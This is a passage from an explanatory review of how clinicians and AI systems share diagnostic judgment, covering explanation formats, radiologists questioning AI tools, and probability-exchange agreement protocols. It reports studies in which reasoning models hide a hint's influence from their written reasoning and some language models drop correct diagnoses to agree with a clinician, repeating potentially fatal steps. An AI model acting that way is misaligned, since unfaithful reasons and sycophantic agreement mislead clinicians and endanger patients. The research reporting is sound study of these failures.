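Solomon and colleagues highlight the roughly 70% accuracy with retrieved examples as the best result, but this figure covers only the cases the AI got right. Accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than with a heat map, and the confidence intervals largely overlap (57% to 81% with examples, 52% to 77% with a heat map). The examples seemed to help most when physicians had little confidence in their diagnosis, but each participant saw only three X-rays in each condition, so these subgroups are very small.

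All three forms of assistance improved on unaided work, but none matched the AI's own 67%. Wrong advice did little visible damage, mainly because the physicians would have got most of those X-rays wrong anyway. If they had accepted every correct diagnosis and done as well as unaided physicians on the rest, they would have scored about 75%. They fell short mostly because they chose a different diagnosis when the AI's was right. With the examples, that happened 31% of the time.

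The method may be limited because it retrieves examples of only one condition. Four X-rays of pneumonia let the physician see that her patient's X-ray resembles pneumonia, but it may just as closely resemble X-rays showing fluid from heart failure. Also showing confirmed examples of the main alternative would let her compare the two, though this experiment didn't test that.

### Evidence without a verdict

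The clearest evidence that the form of assistance matters comes from outside medicine. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was 87.7% accurate and the average person 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were more accurate, so the researchers concentrated on those.

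They then tested nine versions of the assistance, each with a different group of people. Some groups saw only search results or quotations, while others also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. Another group saw two opposing arguments.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
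| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly lower than unaided |
| Two opposing arguments | no clear change | no clear change |

The full output helped most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong. Quotations alone also helped when the AI was right, but did no harm when it was wrong, which is close to what a hospital would want. Jain and colleagues suggest the quotations were still useful when the verdict was wrong because the AI had sometimes found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

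Quotations were also the only one of the nine versions that significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences (*p* = 0.023), though one such result in nine comparisons could be luck. The researchers repeated the test with more people. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority of people with quotations decided the other 280, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided people. But the unaided people had worked earlier, when the participant pool had less practice. In a later round, accuracy with unaided people was 90.3%, so practice may explain part of the gain.

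By that later round, people working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set, and quotations no longer helped. Reasoning shown with a verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were with no assistance. Specialists may well resemble these practised participants, since they can often find the relevant evidence themselves. People may also have few AI errors left to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining human and AI judgments improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

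Checking a sentence is also easier than making a diagnosis. A quotation from a reliable source can settle where Einstein was born, but a quotation about heart failure can't settle whether the patient has it. The finding most likely to apply in hospitals is that a verdict can spoil the benefit of good evidence. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of an AI that recommended treatments for sepsis, is consistent with this. The clinicians who found the system most useful weighed its output as evidence alongside their own assessment.

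Physicians do not always respond to AI explanations as the public does. In the skin-disease experiment that Columbia DBMI describes, fluent explanations reduced the public's accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong, but physicians' accuracy held steady. But *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, warns that explanations may have adverse effects. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises the wider clinical evidence as showing that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

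### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. The written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, so they can't be assumed to be a process explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may have different rates. Vladika and colleagues still warned in September 2026 that language models' justifications can mislead, which is one reason they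 check statements against guidelines instead of relying on the model's own account.

Fok and Weld reply that people do this too. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that people often reach an answer by intuition and construct the reasons afterwards. The cardiologist may have recognised heart failure the moment he saw the patient and thought of the neck veins only when the physician asked. Even so, the physician can still see that the veins are swollen. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, it matters more that a reason is verifiable than that it is faithful.

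This reply works for one reason about one patient but less well over many patients, as Fok and Weld partly concede when they say that faithful explanations can help people learn what an AI is capable of. Suppose an X-ray model has learned to associate pneumonia with images from portable machines, which hospitals use for sicker patients, and a language model attached to it explains each answer by describing a hazy patch. The physician looks for the patch each time and finds it. These false explanations lead her to believe that the model is good at recognising patches, and she has no warning that it will fail when the hospital starts using portable machines for everyone.

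Unfaithful reasons can mislead even about a single patient if the system picks them to support an answer it reached on other grounds. If the physician types "patient with pneumonia" and asks for a second opinion, the system may agree because she suggested the diagnosis, then list the fever, the cough and the hazy patch. She can verify all three, and the patient may still have heart failure. A colleague can do the same, but with the system she can open a new session, describe the patient without naming a diagnosis and see whether the answer changes. She can't run that test on a colleague who has already heard her opinion.

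## Questioning the system in practice

Interrogation means testing a system's answer against the clinician's own knowledge of the case. It differs from receiving an explanation, which takes no work if the clinician doesn't use it. It also differs from redoing the case, where the clinician reviews the same evidence and usually reaches the same opinion.

Suppose an X-ray model reports that the breathless woman has pneumonia, but the physician suspects heart failure. If the screen highlights the lower right lung, that explains the model's answer. If the physician looks at the X-ray again and still thinks the patch is fluid, she has redone the case. To question the answer, the physician asks what else should be true if it is right. A new infection should not appear on last month's X-ray, so she opens that. Fluid from heart failure should shrink after a drug that clears fluid, and infection should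 change much less, so she gives the drug and repeats the X-ray the next morning.

### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) use the term in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, a field study of 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they watched radiologists work through more than 1,000 cases in three departments, one each for diagnosing lung cancer, diagnosing breast cancer and assessing bone age (how mature a child's skeleton is). Each department had an AI tool that gave answers without reasons. The radiologists formed their own judgment before they looked at the tool's answer, and in most cases the two differed.

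| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan, in hundreds of thin slices | Mammogram, in eight views | One X-ray of the hand |
| AI output | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes around suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the marked area closely | Glanced at the area and dismissed it | Looked at the same images again |
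| AI results regularly entered the final judgment | Yes | No | No |

A lung nodule is a small round growth that can look like a blood vessel on a single slice of a CT scan. When the tool circled a spot that a radiologist had not reported, the radiologist zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices, since a vessel continues from one slice to the next and a nodule stops abruptly. The radiologists also changed the contrast to judge how dense the spot was, and opened earlier scans to see whether it had grown. One found three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another rejected two circles after recognising that they marked normal bone.

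The breast radiologists each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes on each. They usually dismissed the tool's extra marks as scars or as spots that had not changed for years. They found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to spot it, and an unexplained mark gave them little help with that decision. They also ignored the tool when it left a worrying area unmarked, because they would not cancel a biopsy just because a mark was missing. In one such case, a radiologist had called a patient back for more images, and a colleague who read the new images judged the area benign. The tool may have been right, but nobody knew the patient's long-term outcome.

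To assess bone age, radiologists compare a child's hand with textbook images spaced a year apart. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the AI tool estimated close to 10. She had no other evidence to test the tool's answer against, so she went back to the same X-ray and textbook to find out why they differed. She learned nothing new and kept her answer. Her colleagues wondered whether the tool relied on the wrist bones, which some of them trusted less than the fingers. The developers could have made the tool highlight the parts of the hand that mattered most to its estimate, but the hospital's version lacked this feature.

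Lebovitz and colleagues report that questioning the system took extra time, though they did not measure it in minutes. One extra minute per patient would add more than an hour and a half to a breast radiologist's day. It would add only about eight minutes for a paediatric radiologist, who might assess seven or eight bone ages a day. Lack of time is therefore a good explanation for what happened in the breast department but a weaker one for bone age, where lack of further evidence seems to have been the main obstacle.

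The study did not measure whether interrogation made diagnoses more accurate. The lung radiologists felt more certain afterwards, but they may have found more cancers, reported more harmless spots, or both. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore a tool that one of them said was "going to pick up everything".

### Designs that prompt questions

The lung radiologists worked out for themselves how to test the tool's answers. Some researchers want the system to prompt such testing, for example by withholding its recommendation. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller (who had no part in INTERNIST-1 or ATTENDING) proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each hypothesis and leaves the choice to the user. For the breathless patient, the physician could enter both pneumonia and heart failure. The system would list the fever as evidence for pneumonia and the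 swollen ankles as evidence for heart failure, along with any evidence against each. QMR critiqued diagnoses in a similar way, but one at a time.

In the closest thing to a test, a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, two opposing arguments made no clear difference to people's accuracy. This is discouraging, but the participants were not clinicians, and a pair of arguments is not quite the same as a list of evidence for each diagnosis.

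Clinicians seem to like the format. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) showed clinicians 14 ways of displaying a recommendation. Their favourites included tables and cards that kept every factor in view, and a diagram that traced why some antibiotics were ruled out and others remained. The clinicians disliked displays they had to click through. The researchers asked about preferences and did not test whether any display led to better decisions.

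Cognitive forcing instead makes the user think before the AI's answer appears, for instance by requiring a diagnosis first. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza cite evidence that such measures can reduce automation bias, although they may demand more mental effort. All the radiologists in the three departments had thought about the case before they saw the AI's answer, but those in two of the departments still rarely tested that answer. Forming a view first gives a clinician something to compare with the AI's answer, but not the evidence needed to decide between them.

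A group in Milan has developed "frictional" designs, which deliberately slow the user down. In its "judicial" design, the clinician sees two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, and must choose between them. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) report in *From Oracular to Judicial* that the design made experienced users more accurate on complex cases (*p* = 0.045). Less experienced users benefited less, possibly because weighing two arguments was too demanding. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weak, because the result is close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from one group of users and one type of case. Users also became more confident, which helps only if they were right.

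The judicial design has a built-in drawback when the AI is already accurate. If the AI's first choice is right for 80 patients in 100, a second diagnosis can help at most the other 20. For the first 80, it adds a persuasive argument for a condition the patient doesn't have. The design therefore makes most sense for cases in which the AI's first choice is often wrong.

Fregosi and colleagues planned a larger comparison, in which medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with a single recommendation and then five with two competing ones. Half the participants get both competing diagnoses from one system, and the rest get opposing arguments from two systems. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the study in 2025. They acknowledge that practice could explain any improvement, since everyone sees the single recommendations first.

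### Looking up facts and consulting a specialist

A language model needs no special design to take questions, because clinicians can type them. Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 US clinicians use a language model on two cases based on real patients. In one case, they had to choose an antibiotic for a woman with a lung transplant, failing kidneys and a severe penicillin allergy. The drugs differed in how well they would work, how much they might harm her kidneys and how they would interact with her other medicines.

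The clinicians mostly used the model to look things up. In 86% of encounters they asked for facts such as doses or guidelines, and in 70% they skimmed the answer. One clinician stated a complete antibiotic plan and asked the model only about the dose. The reply included alternative treatments, but the clinician stopped reading at the dose. Several said they knew the model could analyse the case in more depth but chose not to ask it to, partly to stay in control and partly to avoid long answers.

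Seven of the clinicians used the model however they liked. The other five first had to write a note like one they would send to a specialist, with a summary of the case and a question, and give it to the model. These five read the replies more critically. They checked whether the model had picked up the main problem, and one objected that its first step should have been to give the patient oxygen. The idea is attractive because writing such a note is a form of cognitive forcing that clinicians already practise. But only five people tried it, their tasks came with more guidance than the first group's, and nobody scored their decisions.

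Looking things up also seems to be common in ordinary practice. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises a *JAMA* study of about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians sent to an AI information platform. A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis. These categories don't show how critically anyone read the answers. But clinicians often asked about specialties other than their own, where they have less knowledge to test the answers against. Such questions made up 88% of the total in emergency medicine and at least 35% in every specialty.

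### When the model gives way

A language model's answer can change because of how a clinician asks about it, unlike a circle on a CT scan, which stays the same however closely a radiologist examines it. Questioning the model can therefore alter the answer the clinician is trying to test.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight language models, running each case 20 times. Each model saw the case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and separately with misleading reasoning. Both kinds of reasoning listed possible diagnoses, but only the expert's list included the correct one. The researchers instructed the models to do their own analysis in every condition.

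The expert's reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain probably came from copying, because the correct diagnosis was on the expert's list. Misleading reasoning lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro.

The misleading reasoning also included unsafe next steps, which clinicians had rated by potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. A physician who sees her own mistaken plan repeated in the model's answer may think the model reached it independently.

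In a second experiment, a simulated clinician challenged the models' diagnoses, arguing for the right diagnosis when a model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it switched to the clinician's diagnosis.

The table shows the results for five versions. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem at length before it answers. The last column is calculated by applying the published rates to 100 hypothetical disagreements. The model is initially right in 60 of them, and the clinician is right in the other 40.

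| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong | Model's right answers after the argument (60 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 42 |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 94% | 75% | 53 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% | 67 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26% | 6% | 67 |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning | 12% | 7% | 61 |

Arguing with GPT-4o would correct all 40 of its errors but would also change 58 of its 60 right answers to wrong ones. After the argument, it almost always gives the clinician's own answer, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the clinician is right.

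The two versions of GPT-5 reach the same total in different ways. Without reasoning, GPT-5 corrects 35 errors but changes 27 right answers to wrong ones. With high reasoning, it corrects only 11 errors but changes only 4 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician sees the model change its answer, the new answer is therefore right 56% of the time without reasoning and 74% of the time with high reasoning. A changed answer is better evidence when it comes from a model that seldom changes its answers, although such a model also leaves most of its errors uncorrected.

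The arguments were scripted, and real clinicians may argue less well or give up sooner. Most models were less likely to give way to a weak argument than to a plausible one, but GPT-4o still gave way 79% of the time to diagnoses that no expert would have listed. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

Explaining a wrong diagnosis had opposite effects on different models, so it's hard to give clinicians one rule for arguing with a model. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a right answer 46% of the time when the clinician explained the wrong diagnosis, but only 17% when the clinician just asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 43% with an explanation and 74% without one. Lopez and colleagues suggest that some models may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, though their experiments could not establish the cause.

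When a clinician's misleading reasoning had led GPT-5 away from correct diagnoses, adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" restored them. The statement also kept the benefit of an expert's reasoning. The researchers tested this on three models, and only when the clinician shared reasoning at the start, so it may not work in the middle of an argument. The models also repeated fewer unsafe steps overall with the statement, but it did not reliably reduce the most dangerous ones from GPT-5.

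Another safeguard was to run the same case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half the answers. Averaged across the models, the share of potentially fatal steps they repeated fell from 32% to 5%. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

A clinician can avoid some of the problem by asking for evidence instead of agreement. If she asks which findings would separate heart failure from pneumonia, the model might suggest looking at the patient's neck veins. The suggestion can still be bad, but the state of the veins doesn't depend on how she phrased the question.

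### Questioning late in a shift

Questioning the system takes time. Rahdari and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 92 physicians made better patient-management decisions with GPT-4 than without it, but spent longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians using it, which makes the extra time harder to justify.

Doctors in emergency departments have particularly little time to spare. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a system that combines several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of one emergency department, and only one unit had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the trial. The average patient stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

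Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If that rate held throughout a shift, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start would have a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. Fatigue could plausibly explain the fall within a shift, though departments may also get busier as a shift goes on. It doesn't explain the fall over four weeks, unless the doctors' shifts were getting longer or more tiring. The doctors may have lost interest in a new tool, or learned which patients it could help with. The trial counted how often doctors opened the system, but a tired doctor who opens it may still skim the answer.

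Doctors dropped the system more for some tasks than for others. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which Yesil interprets as doctors saving it for complex decisions. Doctors consult one another in a similar way. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that radiologists ask a colleague only when especially unsure, whereas the hospital's AI tools gave an opinion on every case.

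Having clinicians consult the system only when they are in doubt could save a hospital time, but a physician who is sure that the breathless woman has pneumonia would never open it, and that physician may be the one who most needs to hear about heart failure. The physician would see the objection if the system answered every case in the background and interrupted only when it disagreed. But in the three radiology departments disagreement was the usual result, so a system like theirs would interrupt most of the time.

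## Exchanging estimates until agreement

When a physician argues with a language model, it is hard to tell whether the model changes its answer because of better evidence or just defers to the physician. Instead, the two can exchange only probabilities. For example, they take turns estimating the probability of pneumonia, each revising after seeing the other's last estimate, until the two estimates are close. Under certain conditions, this provably ends in agreement and makes the estimates more accurate.

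### Aumann's theorem and Aaronson's bound

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people cannot "agree to disagree" if they start from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence. Even if they then see different evidence, their estimates must be equal when each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Neither has to know what the other's evidence is. If a physician puts the probability of heart failure at 20%, and a cardiologist who hears this still puts it at 90%, the physician can infer that the cardiologist has strong evidence. The physician should then raise their own estimate.

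*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two such people reach a common estimate by stating and revising their estimates in turn, but not how long this takes. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proved that 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows.

Aaronson also constructed a case in which the number of messages grows almost as fast as 1/ε². Each person holds a series of clues, and each clue makes sense only when combined with the other person's previous clue. Every message therefore settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size.

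Real arguments don't look much like this, as Aaronson points out. Suppose Bob gives something a 5% chance and Alice replies that she gives it 90%. If both are perfectly rational and share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though few people enter an argument expecting that.

### How the protocol works

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect rationality with a condition on each side's track record. Their motivating example is a doctor who notices things that are hard to encode as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch, and a model trained on far more patients than the doctor will ever see. The protocol has four steps:

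1. The model gives a probability based on its own data.
2. The doctor answers with an estimate, which can take the model's figure into account.
3. If the two figures are less than ε apart, the exchange ends. Otherwise the model gives a new figure that takes the doctor's answer into account.
4. They continue in turn until they agree. Both then learn the patient's true diagnosis, which they can use in later cases.

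An earlier example shows how a short exchange might go. The physician and the model both have a blood test result, but only the physician has heard crackles in the patient's lung, and only the model has found a pattern in the patient's records. The model first gives an estimate of 57%. The physician would have said 47% alone, but she knows that the model's figure already includes the blood test, so she combines only the new information in it with her own evidence and answers 73%. With ε set at 0.1, the 16-point gap is too large for the exchange to stop. The blood test and the pattern cannot account for 73%, so the physician must have found something else, and a model that updates correctly moves to 73% as well. They agree in the third round on a figure higher than either would have given alone, whereas averaging 47% and 57% would have produced 52%.

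### Conversation calibration

Ordinary calibration requires that about 40% of the patients to whom the physician gives 40% have pneumonia. Conversation calibration also takes account of what she was replying to. Consider all the past patients for whom the exchange reached a particular round, the model had just given *v*′ and the physician answered *v*. The physician is conversation-calibrated if, for every round and every pair of values,

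average of *y* in that group = *v*,

where *y* is 1 for a patient with pneumonia and 0 for one without. The model must meet the same condition when it replies to the physician.

Suppose the physician answers 40% for 200 patients, just after the model gave 70% for half of them and 20% for the other half. If 55 patients in the first half and 25 in the second have pneumonia, that is 80 of the 200, so her 40% is calibrated in the ordinary sense. She is not conversation-calibrated, because she gave both halves the same estimate even though pneumonia is more common in the half the model rated higher. A physician who double-counted the blood test and answered 91% would not be conversation-calibrated either, since only 73% of such patients have pneumonia.

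A perfectly rational person with a correct prior always meets the condition, but people and programs far from that ideal can meet it too. The condition concerns only the last two estimates, and anyone with enough records can check it without knowing the reasons behind them. The exact same estimate rarely comes up twice, so Collina and colleagues group the other side's estimates into ranges.

### Why the exchange has to end

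Suppose the model gives 70% for 100 patients and the physician answers 40% for all of them. If she is conversation-calibrated, 40 of them have pneumonia. The average squared errors are then

model: 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.33

physician: 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24.

The average squared error falls by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between the two estimates. In general, whenever a conversation-calibrated party replies with a different estimate, this error falls by the square of the difference.

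The exchange continues only for patients on whom the two estimates differ by at least ε, so each further round lowers the error for those patients by at least ε². As long as they make up at least a share δ of all patients, the average error over all patients falls by at least ε²δ per round. That average starts at 1 or less and cannot drop below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

With ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 rounds to bring the two estimates within 10 percentage points of each other for 90% of patients. No emergency physician could go through that many rounds, but the bound is very loose. It allows for an opening error of 1, which occurs only when the model is certain and wrong about every patient. If the model's opening error were 0.15, the same argument would give a bound of 150 rounds. Large disagreements also reduce the error much faster, since a gap of 40 points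 removes 16 times as much as a gap of 10.

In other respects, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Allowing for imperfect calibration doubles the bound to 2,000 rounds. The number of past cases needed grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion here before any constant factor. Accuracy improves on average over many patients, so an exchange can still move both sides away from the truth about an individual patient.

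Collina and colleagues also give a procedure that makes any existing model conversation-calibrated. The model's usual prediction is the first estimate. Later estimates are based on the outcomes of past patients who reached the same round and for whom the physician gave a similar estimate, not on the current patient's data. For example, if 55% of the patients she gave about a 40% chance of pneumonia turned out to have it, the procedure replies with about 55%.

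This correction helps a physician whose estimates are usually too low. But if she is conversation-calibrated, about 40% of those patients have pneumonia, so the model's reply is also about 40% and the exchange ends at her own estimate. A longer exchange is useful only if the model keeps drawing on its own evidence, as it did in the blood-test example.

### Exchanging actions instead of estimates

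Doctors may find it easier to name a treatment than a probability. In a second version of the protocol, each side names its preferred action, using an agreed score between 0 and 1 for each action under each possible diagnosis. They agree when each side rates the other's action at most ε worse than its own.

As before, suppose untreated pneumonia does nine times as much harm as unnecessary antibiotics, so the two mistakes lose 0.9 and 0.1 points. If the estimated probability of pneumonia is *p*, the expected score for treating is *p* − 0.1 points higher than for not treating. If the model's estimate is 90% and the physician's is 30%, both estimates favor antibiotics and the exchange ends at once. If the estimates are 5% and 15%, they favor different actions, but by either estimate the less favored action is only 0.05 points worse. That also counts as agreement when ε = 0.1.

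The calibration condition now requires the physician's underlying probabilities to be right on average among the patients for whom the model named one action and the physician answered with another. A party who rejects the other's action because it looks more than ε worse will then actually gain more than ε on average. The gain per round is proportional to ε instead of ε², which reduces the bound to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds in the example (101 in the full statement).

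However, an action conveys much less than a probability. In the earlier example of a rare disease, a flag from the clinician or the AI alone did not justify treatment, but flags from both did. Exchanging estimates would identify the patients whom both had flagged. If the clinician and the AI exchanged only actions, both would recommend no treatment for every patient, and the exchange would not reveal whom either had flagged.

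*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same thing can happen over many rounds. In one example, two parties hold three clues between them, which move the probability up or down from 50% by 20, then 15, then 10 points. For some combinations of clues, the estimates they exchange are 70%, 55% and then 45%, which is the correct probability given all three clues. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, they should not treat. But parties who exchange only actions keep recommending treatment, because neither can see that the other's estimate has fallen closer to 50%. Overall, they reach the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

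### The matching signs

Even two perfectly rational parties who exchange exact probabilities can agree without learning anything. Suppose patients have a disease exactly when two signs are both present or both absent. The physician can observe only one sign and the model only the other. Each sign is present in half of all patients, independently of the other.

Whatever the model's sign shows, its estimate is 50%. The physician's sign is also uninformative by itself, and the model's estimate adds nothing, so she answers 50% too and they agree immediately. Both are conversation-calibrated, since half of these patients have the disease. But if they had shared their signs instead of only their estimates, they would have diagnosed every patient correctly.

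This does not contradict the 2024 theorem, which guarantees agreement and no loss of accuracy, but not that the two sides pool what they know. Whether they do depends on how their evidence is related. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) describes the matching signs as complements, because each is useless without the other. Signals are substitutes if each is less useful to someone who already knows the other, and for substitutes, agreement does imply accuracy.

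Exchanging estimates does work for the invented group of patients from the no-free-lunch theorem, who had pneumonia exactly when the clinician and the AI disagreed, one giving 60% and the other 20%. A conversation-calibrated clinician who would have said 60% alone, and hears 20% from the AI, would answer 100%, because all such patients in the past had pneumonia. She would get every patient in the group right. The exchange works because the opening estimates vary from patient to patient and so reveal what each side has seen. In the similar example of the matching signs, the opening estimates are always 50%.

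Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that complete failures of this kind are rare. If the probabilities are chosen at random, two perfectly rational people almost always reach the estimate they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly. This gives hospitals limited reassurance, because reaching that estimate can depend on noticing tiny differences. If the model's estimate were 50.01% or 49.99% depending on which sign it had, a perfect reasoner could work out the sign, but a physician who rounds to the nearest five points would treat both estimates as 50%.

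### What the 2025 follow-up requires

In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee that the two sides agree and also pool their information. Their theorem requires two conditions.

One condition, called weak learning, concerns the evidence. Whenever some rule using both sides' findings predicts better for a group of patients than giving them all the same probability, some rule using only one side's findings must also do so, if only slightly. The example of the matching signs violates this condition because the joint rule is perfect but neither sign helps alone. Linear rules, in which each finding adds or subtracts a fixed amount, always satisfy it.

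The other condition concerns behaviour and is stricter than conversation calibration. It requires that, within each group of patients defined by the last two estimates, neither side could have done better by applying a different rule of the permitted kind to its own findings. A physician could not settle on 40% for a group of patients if she could have used their neck veins to tell which were more likely to have heart failure. The 2024 lookup procedure does not ensure this because it stops using the patient's data after the first round.

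Together, the conditions guarantee that the final estimates are about as accurate, on average, as the best linear rule applied to everything both sides know. Suppose both sides have settled on 50% for some group, and a linear rule using all the findings could do better there. By weak learning, one side has findings that would improve on 50% by themselves, so that side should not have settled. The 2025 paper also proves that the back-and-forth can be essential, because in some cases all the best rules are linear and yet no formula for combining the two opening estimates does as well.

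The theorem does not help with the matching signs, for which the best linear rule also gives everyone 50%. It guarantees only what linear rules can achieve, and medical findings do not always combine linearly. The same hazy patch can suggest infection in one patient and fluid in another who has swollen ankles. When the meaning of one side's finding depends on the other's, it is safer to share the findings themselves.

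### Whether people meet the conditions

The two papers by Collina and colleagues are mathematical, and the 2024 paper reports no experiments. But earlier studies of clinicians can test one of its premises. A clinician who is calibrated in the sense required for exchanging actions must be right at least as often as she is wrong when she overrides the AI on a yes-or-no question. In the knee study and the three others where assisted clinicians did worse than the AI alone, the clinicians made more mistaken overrides than correct ones, so at least some of them were not calibrated in this sense.

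That may depend partly on practice. The protocol reveals the true diagnosis after every case, and clinicians who saw whether their overrides were right might become better calibrated.

If the model is conversation-calibrated but the physician is not, each of the model's replies is still, on average, at least as accurate as the physician's estimate before it. But her next estimate can undo the gain, and the exchange may never end. For example, if she insists on 60% for a group of patients of whom 40% have pneumonia, the model will keep replying with about 40%.

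Shi and colleagues suggest correcting the estimates instead of the people or systems that produce them. They tested this with AI agents that each saw a different part of a maze. Asking language models to state probabilities was often no better than asking for their preferred move, because the stated probabilities were unreliable. Performance consistently improved when the researchers corrected the figures using past results. A hospital with enough records could in principle do the same for a physician who is regularly overconfident or leans too far towards the model's last figure. This correction would not work for a physician who just repeats the model's figure, because her answer would contain nothing of what she had seen.

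*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) argues against agreement as the goal because it treats the person and the AI as equals, although the person is accountable for the decision and chooses when to consult the system and when to stop. In the paper's method, the two exchange lists of possible answers along with ordinary messages. The system's list should rarely omit the right diagnosis if the physician's list contains it, and should usually add it if hers doesn't. The user sets how often each kind of failure may occur. An algorithm adjusts the system's lists from case to case to stay within those limits, without assuming anything about how the person behaves.

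The method kept to its limits in an experiment where people recruited online solved picture puzzles, and in simulated medical diagnosis where a language model played the human. Stricter or looser limits changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. No clinicians took part. The parties exchanged lists instead of probabilities, so the results don't show whether people can reach agreement by trading estimates. Like the agreement protocol, the method must be given the right answer after each case.

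## Who judges first

In the agreement protocol, the model gives the first estimate and the doctor responds. A perfectly rational doctor would allow for having heard the model first, but real doctors and language models both tend to drift towards an opinion they have already seen. Who judges a case first can therefore affect the decision.

### Three possible orders

If the AI goes first, the physician reads "pneumonia, 90%" before forming her own view of what is wrong with the breathless woman. If the physician goes first, she settles on heart failure and then consults the system, often typing in her diagnosis along with the case. In the third arrangement, the physician and the system each record an answer from the same facts before either receives the other's.

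| Order | Who has seen the other's opinion | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The clinician | The clinician adopts the AI's mistake. |
| Clinician first | The AI, if the clinician enters her diagnosis | The AI repeats the clinician's mistake, or she defends it. |
| Both independently | Neither | They disagree and she can't tell who is right. |

The argument for independent judgments has four premises:

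1. The clinician and the AI make partly different errors, so each could correct some of the other's.
2. Whoever sees the other's opinion before judging moves towards it, and so repeats errors they would have avoided alone.
3. Disagreement draws attention to a possible error, and agreement is reassuring only if the two opinions formed separately.
4. When the two disagree, the clinician can usually find out which is right.

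If all four hold, the clinician and the AI should each commit to an answer before they compare. Bihorac reports that a 2026 review by W. Michael Brode in *JAMA Internal Medicine* recommends at least that clinicians form an assessment before consulting AI.

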